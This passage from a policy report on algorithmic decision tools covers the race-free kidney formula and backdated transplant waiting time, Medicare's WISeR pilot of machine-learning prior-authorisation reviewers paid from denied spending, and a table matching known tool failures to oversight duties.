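| 2021, without race | 19.7 | 19.7 |

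Under the old formula, the White man qualified but the Black man with the same blood test did not. In September 2021 a task force of two kidney organisations recommended the new formula. The national transplant network, which sets the rules for every transplant hospital, barred race-based estimates in July 2022. From January 2023 it required hospitals to find Black candidates whom the old formula had delayed and apply for backdated waiting time for them. The Associated Press reported that by mid-March 2024 more than 14,300 candidates had gained an average of two years of waiting time, and more than 2,800 of them had received a transplant.

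Some of those people would have received a kidney anyway. Donated kidneys are also scarce, so moving one group up the list made others wait longer. The correction redistributed places based on when patients would have qualified without the adjustment.

The new formula widened the gap in median error between Black patients and others from about three units to more than seven, Inker and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (2021). The old formula overestimated kidney function by 3.7 units in Black patients and 0.5 in others. The new one underestimated it by 3.6 in Black patients and overestimated it by 3.9 in others. Underestimating kidney function can bring earlier treatment but can also lead doctors to reduce drug doses. In the same study, adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the race-free estimate more accurate and narrowed the gap, which suggests that a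 better measurement can help more than removing an input.

The transplant network could make the change quickly because it had authority over all its hospitals, and it could correct past decisions because old blood tests were on file. No single body has similar authority over the bail tools that thousands of counties use.

### Medicare's paid reviewers

Medicare is testing a system in which private companies have a financial interest in refusing coverage. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), began in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington in January 2026 and is due to run until the end of 2031. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) describes it as one of the largest expansions of prior authorisation in traditional Medicare's history.

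The pilot covers more than a dozen services, including spinal steroid injections and electrical nerve stimulators. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains that a provider can ask for approval first, or treat the patient and have the claim reviewed before payment. The companies doing the reviews use tools such as machine learning and receive a share of the spending they prevent, whereas Medicare pays its ordinary contractors for the cost of their reviews.

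Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that CMS added safeguards under which a clinician must review every denial, a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, and poor quality scores reduce its pay. The penalty for lost appeals is weak if few patients appeal. Suppose a company earns $500 for each denial and 100 of its denials are wrong. If 20 of those patients appeal and win, the company loses $10,000 and keeps $40,000.

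The early problems were mostly administrative. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records, and *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes delays, denials and reports of patient harm. Letters in a later release show that in February the New Jersey company had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. Ohio's online portal missed two opening dates. CMS also questioned the pattern of denials in Washington. Hospitals there told their state association that approvals were taking four to eight weeks for procedures they had once completed in about two.

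The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start. The letters show that CMS was supervising the companies, but they do not show how many denials were wrong. In June DelBene's office complained that CMS had released no comprehensive data on the programme, so outsiders cannot yet calculate an error rate.

Congress has not stopped the pilot. In May GAO concluded that the notice creating the pilot was a rule, not guidance as the health department had argued, and that CMS should have sent it to Congress before it took effect. Olsen (2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*) reports that the Senate then defeated a repeal attempt on party lines. Hanson gives the vote as 46 to 50. A House committee has voted to cut off the pilot's funding, but a temporary spending law kept the programme running until 11 December 2026.

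### Matching duties to failures

The table matches known failures with the duty most likely to have exposed or prevented each one.

| Failure | Duty that would probably have helped | Was it in force? |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho's Medicaid formula used 733 of 3,512 records | Publish the build data, or test before use | No |
| Arkansas's software miscoded cerebral palsy | Check the software's results against hand-worked cases | No |
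| PATTERN counted joining a programme as finishing it | Yearly validation by outsiders | Yes, and reviewers found the error |
| A hospital tool ranked Black patients as healthier than they were | Compare illness by race at each score | No |
| The 2009 kidney formula delayed Black patients' waiting time | Identify tools that use race | Only from 2025, after the transplant network had acted |
| Louisiana cancelled Calvin Alexander's parole hearing | Ban decisions based on a score alone | No |

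Many of the newer laws favour human review. It would have helped most clearly in Alexander's case, because the board could have considered his age, illness and conduct. It helps much less when the formula itself is wrong. The doctors in Obermeyer and colleagues' study, for example, did little to correct the hospital tool's scores.
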